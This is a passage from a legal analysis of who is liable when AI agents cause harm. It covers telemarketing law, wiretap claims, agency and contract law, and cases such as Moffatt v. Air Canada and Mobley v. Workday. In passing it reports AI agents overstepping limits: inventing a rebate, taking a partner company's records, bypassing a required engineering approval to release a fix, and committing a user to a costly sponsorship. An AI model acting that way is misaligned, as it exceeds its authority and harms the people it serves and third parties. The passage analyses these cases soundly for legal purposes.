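The weight courts should give the FCC's examples was uncertain long before *McLaughlin*. DISH challenged the examples in the D.C. Circuit, which dismissed the petition on 22 January 2014, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Dish Network Decision Fails to Clear the Muddied Telephone Consumer*. The dismissal gave DISH much of what it wanted, because the court treated the guidance as not binding on other courts, as Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court Holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law in TCPA* reports. DISH still faced a government lawsuit over calls that it and its retailers made, which it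 settled in 2020 for $210 million.

Claimants must also give enough facts to connect the seller to the message, usually before they can demand any internal documents. In February 2026, a federal court in northern Texas dismissed *Horton v. Molina Healthcare*, a suit over three texts about healthcare plans that gave two different callback numbers. TCPAWorld's *TOUGH CROWD* (2026) is openly sympathetic to defendants but still calls the dismissal surprising, since the requirements for stating a TCPA claim are not high. According to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026), a judge in Arizona dismissed only part of a complaint two months later by another claimant without a lawyer, who alleged that a convenience store chain and a mobile marketing company had sent him 350 texts in under three years.

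AI makes it harder to prove a company's connection to a call. A customer who hears a synthetic voice from an unfamiliar number may not know which business the call was for, let alone which platform or model was used.

### Whether a model provider can be the caller

A provider that only supplies the model has a strong defence to direct liability. It does not dial, pick the customers or set the hours, and it often does not know that a campaign is under way. The FCC's 2013 remark about companies that merely make a product fits such a provider well.

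The best argument against the provider is that its model writes what the solar seller's agent says. The FCC decided that YouMail was not the caller partly because its users wrote most of each message. But it reached the same decision about TextMe, which wrote the whole invitation and profited from it. A provider whose model follows a customer's system prompt has less control over the content than TextMe had, and its only stake in the solar sales is its usage fee.

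Act (a) gives the customers a slightly better argument that the provider made the calls. After the update, the model failed to record their requests to stop, so in a sense the provider's software helped determine who received the later calls. But the failure affected the seller's list, and the seller launched the campaign that used it. The FCC distinguished between placing a call and having "some role, however minor, in the causal chain". A faulty opt-out record is a bigger role than most, but the natural claims for such a fault are negligence or product liability.

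The customers might also cite a different part of the 2015 order. A beauty salon had hired Textmunications to text its customers. Textmunications stored the numbers, and another firm, Air2Web, transmitted the messages. The two firms argued that neither had an autodialer, because neither system could both store and dial. The FCC replied that companies cannot avoid the TCPA by dividing the ownership of equipment that works together. By analogy, an AI call is still an artificial-voice call when one company makes the voice and another dials. This reasoning shows that the TCPA covers the call, but not that every owner of a component is the caller. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit also set aside the order's wider definition of an autodialer, though not its test for who initiates a call.

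A model provider is more exposed to direct liability when it also sells phone calling. OpenAI's outbound calling, for example, works without a separate voice platform. For such calls, OpenAI would have to defend itself as a calling platform would, by showing that its customer decided whether, when and whom to call. It would probably succeed if the customer's server triggered each call, unless OpenAI knew that the customer was using the service unlawfully.

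Vicarious liability fits less well, because the seller makes calls to sell its own panels, not on behalf of the provider, so the provider is not its principal. A claimant might argue that providers control their customers because they set rules of use and can cut customers off. But in *Charvat*, the trial judge found that EchoStar did not control its retailers, although they sold EchoStar's own product and it could discipline or drop them for breaking telemarketing law. Ratification has the same problem, since *Kristensen* requires that the caller acted, or claimed to act, as the other company's legal agent. The position would be different if a provider hired a firm to sell the provider's own subscriptions by phone, because the provider would then be the seller.

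### Lowry v. OpenAI

In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, Virginia consumer William Lowry asks a court to go much further and hold OpenAI directly liable for marketing texts. According to TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS*, a company called Fresh Start Group sent the texts through numbers obtained from Twilio, which sells phone and messaging services to software developers. Lowry says Twilio is liable too.

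Lowry wants to represent everyone in the United States who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, if their number was on the do-not-call registry and OpenAI did not have their consent. That would cover the customers of thousands of unrelated businesses. TCPAWorld estimates the theoretical exposure at over a trillion dollars. It assumes, from anecdotal experience, that hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day rely on OpenAI's models and that at least 1% are illegal. With 200 million messages a day, the sum is:

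- 200 million × 1% × $500 = $1 billion a day
- $1 billion × 365 days × 4 years = about $1.5 trillion

A TCPA claim can reach back four years. The inputs are guesses, so the total is a poor guide to what OpenAI could owe, but it explains why a law firm would rather sue one model provider than hundreds of small senders.

The theory would also change how the do-not-call rules count messages. A person can sue only after receiving two or more calls from, or on behalf of, the same entity. One text from a solar company and one from a debt-relief firm do not support a claim if each business is the entity, but they might if OpenAI is the entity and both businesses used its models.

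TCPAWorld sees "massive hurdles" for the suit. The biggest is the 2015 test, because nothing in TCPAWorld's account of the complaint suggests that OpenAI picked the recipients or told Fresh Start Group when to text them. TCPAWorld thinks the suit might have some merit if Lowry can show that OpenAI knew or should have known that people were constantly using its products to violate the TCPA. That standard is easier to meet than the FCC's, which refers to a platform that has *knowingly* let its clients break the law. Even if OpenAI knew that some of its customers sent illegal texts, it may not have known that Fresh Start Group did. OpenAI's logs might help show that it knew, but a text offering debt relief does not show whether the recipient agreed to get it.

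The proposed class definition is also flawed because it depends on whether OpenAI has consent, while people ordinarily give consent to the business that wants to contact them. A customer who asked a shop for weekly offers would seem to belong to the class if the shop wrote the offers with ChatGPT. Even TCPAWorld, which takes the suit seriously, says such a broad definition would never succeed.

Lowry's complaint is about texts, which is a further obstacle in some courts. The Seventh Circuit has held that texts are not "telephone calls" for private do-not-call claims, which WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes as a potentially significant defence for businesses. But in January 2026, the chief judge of a federal court in southern Texas held in *Alvarez v. Fiesta Nissan* that texts do count, using an analogy about farm equipment that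 Guidry, a lawyer who writes for TCPAWorld, calls odd. The Arizona judge reached the same result from Ninth Circuit precedent.

No ruling on Lowry's theory has been reported. Other claimants have so far mostly sued parties more closely involved in the calls. For example, the proposed class action over AI calls that Law360 reported in July 2026 is against the law firms that were looking for clients.

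### Who paid for the fake Biden calls

The New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024 show how far along the chain of participants regulators went when the wrongdoing was deliberate. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls to thousands of voters. A New Orleans magician made the recording for $150. The calls appeared to come from the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

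The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for faking the caller ID, which federal law prohibits when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. The fine therefore did not test the FCC's new ruling on AI voices. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, agreed to pay $1 million. It had given the calls the highest grade of caller-ID signature without properly checking the caller's right to use the number. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

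Neither of the FCC's penalties was against the maker of the voice tool. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, concluded that the voice was probably made with ElevenLabs software, and ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account involved. The League of Women Voters sued Kramer and companies that had helped send the calls, but not ElevenLabs.

The regulators' choice follows from the rules they used. Kramer chose the message and the false number, and Lingo had a specific duty to check who was calling. No comparable rule required a maker of voice software to verify whose voice a customer was copying. The software did what its user wanted. If it had cloned the voice without being asked, the case would have raised a different question.

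### The FTC's rule against helping unlawful telemarketers

Another federal regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has a rule written for suppliers. The FTC enforces consumer-protection law and administers the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits many of the same things as the TCPA, including sales calls to people who have told the seller to stop and false statements about the offer. The rule also covers sellers that get others to make the calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* against a company that helps people apply for disability benefits alleges that the defendants "initiated or caused others to initiate" millions of unlawful robocalls.

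Section 310.3(b) is the important part for a platform or model provider. It prohibits giving a seller or telemarketer "substantial assistance or support" while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are violating the rule's main provisions. The supplier can be liable without initiating any calls. The FTC has used this section against companies that carry calls over the internet. One of them, Globex Telecom, and its associates agreed in 2020 to pay $2.1 million to settle the FTC's first consumer-protection case against such a provider.

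A model that conducts the whole sales conversation would probably count as substantial assistance, since there would be no call without it. The provider's liability therefore depends on what it knew. "Consciously avoids knowing" covers a company that suspects a violation and deliberately doesn't look, but not one that was only careless. In the solar case, the provider didn't know about the 600 requests or the imaginary rebate, and neither did the seller at first. Assistance liability almost never covers conduct that is truly unforeseen.

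The provider's position changes once somebody tells it what the agent is doing. Suppose a rival solar company sends the provider recordings of the agent promising the rebate, and the provider leaves the seller's account running without investigating. If the agent makes the same promise to 20 more customers, the FTC could argue that the provider had at least avoided knowing about those calls. The penalty can exceed $50,000 per violation, so even 20 calls could in theory cost more than $1 million. This gives providers a reason to act on complaints. Unfortunately, it also gives them a reason not to monitor too closely, although a provider that deliberately stayed ignorant would risk liability under the same rule.

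The customers can rarely sue under this rule, because federal law lets private parties do so only if each has lost more than $50,000. In practice, the FTC, the Justice Department and the states enforce it.

### Wiretap claims against AI call vendors

California law gives private claimants a more promising way to hold suppliers liable. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping statute from 1967, prohibits outsiders from listening in on a phone call without the consent of everyone on it. A person can recover $5,000 per violation, ten times the TCPA's basic amount, without proving any loss.

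In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a woman phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza. An AI assistant from ConverseNow, a company that automates restaurants' phone orders, answered the call and took her name, address and card details. She said she had not known that another company was processing the conversation. ConverseNow asked a federal judge in San Francisco to dismiss the case, but in August 2025 the judge allowed wiretap claims to proceed.

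The dispute was over whether ConverseNow was an outsider to the calls. A party to a conversation cannot wiretap it, and some judges regard a vendor as an extension of the business that uses it, like a tape recorder on the restaurant's desk. Other judges ask whether the vendor is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. ConverseNow allegedly used call data to improve its products, which made it look more like an outsider listening in.

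Plaintiffs have also made the same argument against a model provider. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over the AI software that those companies used in their call centres. Google argued that it could not use the calls to train its models without its customers' permission. In February 2025, another federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the relevant question was whether Google had the capability to use the calls this way, not whether it had done so.

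Both decisions came at an early stage, when the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and neither made the vendor pay anything. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that claimants continue to bring wiretap cases over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.

In *Taylor* and *Ambriz*, the claimants had phoned the business, but the same reasoning could apply to an outbound call to somebody in California. If all 600 people in act (a) lived there and each had one valid claim, their claims would total $3 million (600 × $5,000). They could sue the voice platform or the model provider without showing that either had initiated a call. They could also sue the solar seller for helping an outsider to listen, even though the seller is a party to the conversation.

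The wiretap claim, however, has little to do with what went wrong in act (a). It arises because the service is designed so that another company's software hears the customer, so it could apply equally to a polite call that the customer was happy to receive. The agent's behaviour matters less than what the customer is told at the start of the call and what the contract with the vendor allows. Saying at the start that an outside company's AI will process and record the conversation lets the customer hang up, and makes it much easier to argue that anyone who stays on the line has consented. A contract that prevents the vendor from using the recordings for its own purposes also helps, at least before judges who do not treat the mere ability to use them as enough to support the claim.

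## When the agent's words and acts are treated as the deployer's

Telemarketing law settles much of the liability for act (a), the solar seller's 600 unwanted calls. It helps the 40 customers in act (b), who were promised a rebate, less, and it doesn't help the partner company in act (c), whose records the agent took. Their claims depend largely on whether the law treats the agent's words and acts as the seller's own.

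Agency law deals only with people and companies. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US case law, a legal agent has to agree to act for the principal and under its control, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. Software cannot agree to anything, so a comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. IMDA's working group briefly discussed whether agency rules could still make a deployer responsible for its AI agent, then turned to contract and negligence.

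Courts have two ways around this obstacle. They can treat the AI agent as a tool, so that its output is the deployer's own statement or act, just as a misprinted price list is the shop's own statement. Or they can compare it to an employee, which would make the deployer vicariously liable, meaning liable for the agent's wrong even if the deployer did nothing wrong itself. The choice affects how much the victim must prove, because under the tool approach many claims succeed only if the deployer was also careless or acted deliberately.

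### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for what its software says involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the site to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within the deadline. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused to pay.

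In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed it from liability for information from its human staff. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the airline as arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but that was tribunal member Christopher Rivers's summary of the airline's position, which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

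Although the chatbot's words counted as Air Canada's, Moffatt still needed a legal claim. Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company with a duty of care carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

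Lawyers cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* far more often than its rank would justify. Business Law Today points out that the decision does not come from a court. Hedley (2024), in a commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions.

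The airline also did not explain how the chatbot worked, which another company might do. It claimed that its contract terms protected it but never supplied them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such terms would. The solar seller could do better on both points if it had tested the updated model before using it and had told customers that only written offers count.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

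*Moffatt* concerned bad information. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a dispute over much larger sums, in which a company wanted to escape a contract that its software had already made.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader on it. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program lost access to those prices, leaving few offers on Quoine's exchange. Quoine's software calculated from those offers that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. The software then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

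That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when the exchange supplied too little data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for some 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

The judges readily accepted that two programs had made the contracts without any human knowing the terms. The dispute was about mistake. In Singapore, as in other common-law countries, a party that made a fundamental mistake about a contract's terms can escape the contract if the other side knew of the mistake. A court can sometimes also grant relief if the other side merely should have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

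The majority considered the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened, so the trades stood.

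Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. That question was easy to answer because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody else had acquired rights in the bitcoin and B2C2 would lose only a windfall.

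The majority's approach relies on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. What the programmer had in mind is a fair guide to what such a program would do, but a much poorer guide to a language model, which can produce sentences that nobody planned. The trial judge had already remarked that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". IMDA's working group saw a danger that companies would disclaim responsibility for an AI agent because it had behaved unexpectedly. The group also had doubts about Mance's test, because contracts become less certain if they depend on what a court later considers commercially reasonable.

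Knowledge also matters for act (a), because a knowing violation can triple the damages. A company is generally taken to know what its legal agents learn in the course of their work. If a human salesperson had heard the 600 requests to stop, the seller would struggle to deny that it knew of them. The rule does not directly cover software. Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, a court would look at what the people who built and ran the agent knew, and at first none of them knew of the requests. But the requests were in the seller's transcripts, and a judge may not want to treat a company as knowing less about its customers because it has replaced its staff with software.

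### Electronic agents in US law

US state law already covers contracts made by software. According to Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, and New York has its own law. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to one without review by an individual. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent, and the drafters' comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it.

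Under section 14 of the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its force merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A company therefore cannot avoid a contract just because no human was involved, but it can still argue that the agent's action was not legally attributable to it.

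That argument is hard to make for a company that configured the agent and put it to work. The drafters of the 1999 act assumed that software would stay within its preset programming, but they also foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under the act, a person who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent, such as ordering 100 panels instead of 10, can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to correct it. A company whose own program makes the error has no equivalent right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Both statutes concern electronic records, so they fit a text message or an emailed offer better than a promise spoken over the phone, though ordinary contract law enforces many spoken promises.

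### The UN model law on unexpected actions

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting that directly addresses unpredictable software. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it is the clearest statement so far of how contract law might handle unexpected actions by an AI agent.

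Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot deny responsibility solely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. In the solar case, all three point to the seller. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish what a company knew or intended when its software acted, but left this to judges.

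Article 8 gives the deployer a limited escape. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought that existing law was enough. Under it, the other party to the contract cannot rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

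The first condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because language models are known to invent facts. A customer could argue that any company that lets one discuss prices should expect it to invent a discount eventually. The seller could reply that it had no reason to expect this particular rebate. The guide calls for an objective assessment of all the circumstances, which allows either argument.

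The model law does not cover the relationship between a deployer and its suppliers, so if the solar seller has to honour the rebate, it can still bring whatever claim it has against the model provider. Companies can also replace the default rules by agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

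### The 40 rebates

In act (b), the seller will find it very hard to deny that the promise was its own, because it chose the agent, wrote its instructions and sent it to talk to customers about solar panels. A court that applied agency law would probably reach the same result, because customers could argue that the agent had apparent authority to speak for the seller. Frankfurt Kurnit expects customers to make this argument about AI agents. A line in the system prompt that forbids discounts would not help the seller, because customers never see it.

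How much the 40 customers recover depends on the type of claim. If the agent promised each of them $2,000 and that promise became part of their contracts, the seller owes 40 × $2,000 = $80,000. How carefully the seller tested the agent doesn't matter, because a party that breaks a contract usually has to pay even if it was careful.

The seller could argue that the promise was a mistake. This should fail unless the customers knew or should have known that something was wrong, and a $2,000 rebate on a solar installation sounds like an ordinary promotion. A promise of free panels and $50,000 in cash would be suspicious enough that a court would probably release the seller from it under any of the approaches in *Quoine* or under article 8.

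The seller has a better defence in the written contract. Buyers of solar panels usually sign one, and it may include a clause stating that it contains the whole agreement, which can exclude earlier spoken promises. The customers would then have to claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, and show that the seller was careless. They would normally recover only what they lost by believing the promise. If 40 customers had each turned down an equivalent offer that was $500 cheaper, they would recover $20,000 in total, but a customer who would have bought the same panels at the same price anyway has lost nothing. Moffatt recovered the whole promised discount, but Rivers had accepted that Moffatt would not have taken the trip at the full fare.

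Some customers may prefer to cancel. US contract law generally allows this if a false statement about something important persuaded them to sign, even if the seller made the statement innocently. If the seller learns of the rebate but keeps signing up customers who mention it, the seller may ratify the promise.

An AI agent can also commit its user to buying something. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

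Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. That is sensible as a matter of actual authority, but the other party cannot see what the user asked for. A court would also have to decide what the organisers could reasonably believe, and whether they knew they were negotiating with software. Companies that let AI agents make purchases would be wise to set a spending limit and tell counterparties about it.

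### Wrongful acts and the drunken sailor

Act (c) is harder for the victim to sue over. A court might well treat the agent's entry into the partner's system as the seller's own act, but the main claims for interfering with someone else's computer require intent, and nobody at the seller intended this. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against an AI shopping agent that logged into people's Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court thought Amazon would probably win under computer-crime law, and the case has since gone to the Ninth Circuit. But Perplexity designed its agent to log in, whereas the solar seller did not design its agent to take records.

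If the thief had been an employee, the partner would have a simpler argument, because vicarious liability does not require the employer to have intended or even suspected the wrong. Courts traditionally decide whether an act falls within the scope of employment by asking whether the employee was doing the kind of work the job involved and was at least partly trying to serve the employer. An employer cannot escape liability just by showing that it had forbidden the act. It is also liable for minor deviations, which lawyers call detours, but generally not for a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own.

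*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, a 1968 Second Circuit decision, is the leading American case on unexpected conduct. A US Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn for repairs. One night, a seaman came back drunk from shore leave and, for no apparent reason, turned wheels on the drydock wall that controlled the valves letting water into its tanks. The ship tipped and slid off its supports, and part of the drydock sank. The drydock's owner sued the government, which argued that the seaman had not been serving the Coast Guard in any way.

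Judge Henry Friendly agreed about the seaman's motives but held the government liable. In his view, a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". The Coast Guard had to give its crew access to the drydock at all hours, and it was predictable that a returning sailor might damage the drydock, carelessly or deliberately. The exact way he did so did not need to be predictable. But the government would not have been liable, Friendly added, if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because the ship's presence in the drydock had not created that risk.

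In *Bushey*, Friendly treated harm as foreseeable if an enterprise could expect it from its activity over the long run, despite all reasonable precautions. Negligence courts instead ask what a careful person would have guarded against. Friendly's test is useful for AI agents because some failures are almost certain, even though individual ones are hard to predict.

Under this test, the partner in act (c) would argue that companies create a characteristic risk when they give an AI agent a sales goal, software tools and access to other companies' systems. Agents sometimes get around restrictions to finish a task. IMDA's working group discussed an agent that needed approval from the head of engineering to release a software fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent worked around the requirement and released the fix. If the solar seller's agent had instead started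 mining cryptocurrency on a stranger's computers, the seller could compare this to the sailor burning down the bar.

Many courts apply a narrower test than Friendly did and still require that the employee meant to serve the employer. An AI agent might pass that test more easily than the sailor would, because it has no off-duty time or personal grudges. The contact records the agent took were also useful for selling solar panels.

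### Should an AI agent count as an employee?

So far, mostly academics want to extend employer liability to AI. In a 2023 article on "employed algorithms", the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed treating a company as the employer of an algorithm that it controls and benefits from (cited in Herbosch 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*).

The main argument for this rule is that companies should not be able to reduce their liability by replacing people with software. If a salesperson had copied the partner's records to find new customers, the seller would probably have had to pay the $200,000. It seems odd that the partner should get nothing because the seller used software instead. The rule would also spare victims the cost of finding out which part of a complicated system failed, and give deployers a reason to supervise their agents closely. Mukherjee and Chang go further and propose strict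 liability for the enterprise, because human and AI contributions to a decision may be impossible to separate.

The most serious objection is that no employee is at fault. Employer liability holds an employer responsible for an employee's wrong, so the employee must have committed one. An AI agent owes no legal duties and, as Mukherjee and Chang note, lacks the consciousness and culpability on which legal accountability normally rests. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. This works well for acts (b) and (c), since a human who invented a rebate or copied a partner's records would have done something wrong.

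Comparing an agent's acts with a human's works less well for errors that no human would make. An AI agent might make half as many mistakes as the average salesperson, but some of them might be bizarre. If each act were compared separately, the deployer would be liable for every bizarre mistake and get no credit for the mistakes the agent avoided. That may be acceptable, since employers of excellent staff are also liable for their rare lapses. But it amounts to strict liability for whatever looks careless, and some judges would prefer to leave such a change to legislators.

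It is also unclear which company would be the employer. The model provider trained the model and changed its behaviour with an update, while the seller gave it a job and daily instructions. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts usually hold liable the firm that controlled the work in question. For a sales call, this would normally be the seller. The provider would be more like a college that trained the employee, although, unlike a college, it can quickly change the model's behaviour after the model has started work.

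Yao draws a different conclusion from the same law. Vicarious liability usually stops at independent contractors, because the people who hire them choose the result but not the method. In Yao's view, a user who gives an AI agent a broad goal is in a similar position, so liability for a harmful method should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. If the agent adopts a new goal of its own, which Yao calls a "computational frolic", the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective product.

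This protects consumers such as Heyneman, but the argument is weaker for businesses. When a company hires a contractor, the victim can sue the contractor, but a victim can't sue an AI agent. The solar seller also chose the agent's tools and permissions, so it would be liable as the deployer even under Yao's theory. And the idea of a frolic assumes an employee with a private life. If any sufficiently strange action counted as a frolic, deployers could escape liability for their agents' worst behavior. California has already barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

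Herbosch doubts that the law needs a new framework and sees AI agents as broadly similar to traditional products. On this view, negligence and product liability are mostly adequate with some adjustments, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The partner in act (c) might still want the employee analogy, because negligence and product liability often exclude purely financial losses. Employer liability would not automatically avoid that exclusion, since the employer is liable only for what the employee would have owed. But a human who deliberately took the records would probably have committed an intentional wrong, and the restrictions on financial loss mostly apply to careless wrongs.

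### How agency law reached a software supplier

Agency law has had its largest effect on AI in a case where the alleged legal agent was a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes, as Kirin Chang recounts in the *Stanford Law Review*. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but not the employers.

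Federal laws against employment discrimination cover employers, employment agencies and any "agent" of an employer. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not show that Workday was an employment agency. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that he then added the argument that employers delegate part of their selection decisions to Workday. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that on 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin again rejected the employment-agency theory but allowed the claims against Workday as the employers' agent to proceed.

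The decision depended on what Workday's software allegedly did. Employers have traditionally decided which applicants to reject and which to interview, and Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated this function to the software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that she relied heavily on the software's degree of automation and decision-making authority. She also seems to have been concerned about a gap in the law. O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* describes a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool designed to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employer. If only employers could be liable, there might be nobody to hold responsible for this deliberate discrimination, because the employer would not know about it and the law would not cover the vendor.

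The ruling is narrower than some summaries suggest. The alleged agent is Workday itself, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. The ruling does not make software a legal agent, although Frankfurt Kurnit writes that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent. The ruling also depends on statutes that expressly cover agents. According to O'Hagan Meyer, Workday had not disputed that agents can be liable when employers delegate traditional functions to them, so Lin did not have to resolve a dispute on that point.

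In May 2025, Lin let Mobley represent applicants aged 40 or over who join the age claim, while his request to certify a wider class remained undecided, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026. On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, describes the order as denying most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss the amended claims. The latest reported step is a magistrate judge's ruling on the exchange of evidence, which CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) covered on 27 August. No court has yet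 found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

### When a model provider would be the deployer's legal agent

A model provider is a company, so it can be a legal agent, but most providers have not agreed to act for their customers. They sell access to the same model, on their own terms, to anyone who accepts the rules of use. A solar company, a hospital and a student may all use it, and the provider does not represent any of them. Similarly, a phone company does not represent a salesperson just because it carries the salesperson's calls.

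Workday's alleged role was different because it performed a specific task that its customers would otherwise have done themselves. The table compares this with two possible roles for the provider in the solar case:

| | Workday, as Mobley alleges | Provider that only supplies the model | Provider that runs the sales calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Screening applicants for employers | Generating text or speech for any customer | Selling panels for the solar company |
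| Who sets the criteria | Workday's software, at least in part | The seller, through its prompt and tools | The provider, within the seller's instructions |
| Who deals with individual cases | Workday's software | The seller's agent, built on the model | The provider's agent |
| Legal agent of the customer? | Plausible, according to Judge Lin | Probably not | Probably yes |

Supplying the model does not by itself make the provider the seller's legal agent, even though the model makes the decisions in the middle column and composed the sentence about the rebate. The seller built the AI agent that used the model and decided what job it would do. If supplying a component that makes choices were enough, the provider would be the legal agent of every business that used its model, including those it had never heard of. Agency requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and a standard contract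 for access to a model is weak evidence that they did.

The answer could change as providers sell more complete services. Suppose the provider offers a finished "AI sales representative", writes the script, decides which customers qualify for a discount and takes a commission on each sale. The solar company would then have delegated a traditional business function, much as Mobley says employers did. A clause denying any agency relationship would not settle the matter, as the verdict against DISH showed.

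Such a provider would not relieve the seller of liability. The provider's promises within its actual or apparent authority, including the 40 rebates, would normally bind the seller. A court might also treat the seller as knowing whatever the provider's staff learned about the campaign. The provider would owe the seller duties of loyalty and care and would have to follow its lawful instructions, and the seller could sue if a careless model update breached those duties. Outsiders would gain less than *Mobley* might suggest, because few laws outside employment discrimination make a company liable simply for being somebody's agent. To recover from the provider, the partner in act (c) would still have to show that the provider itself had committed a wrong.

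## Negligence and the problem of conduct nobody foresaw

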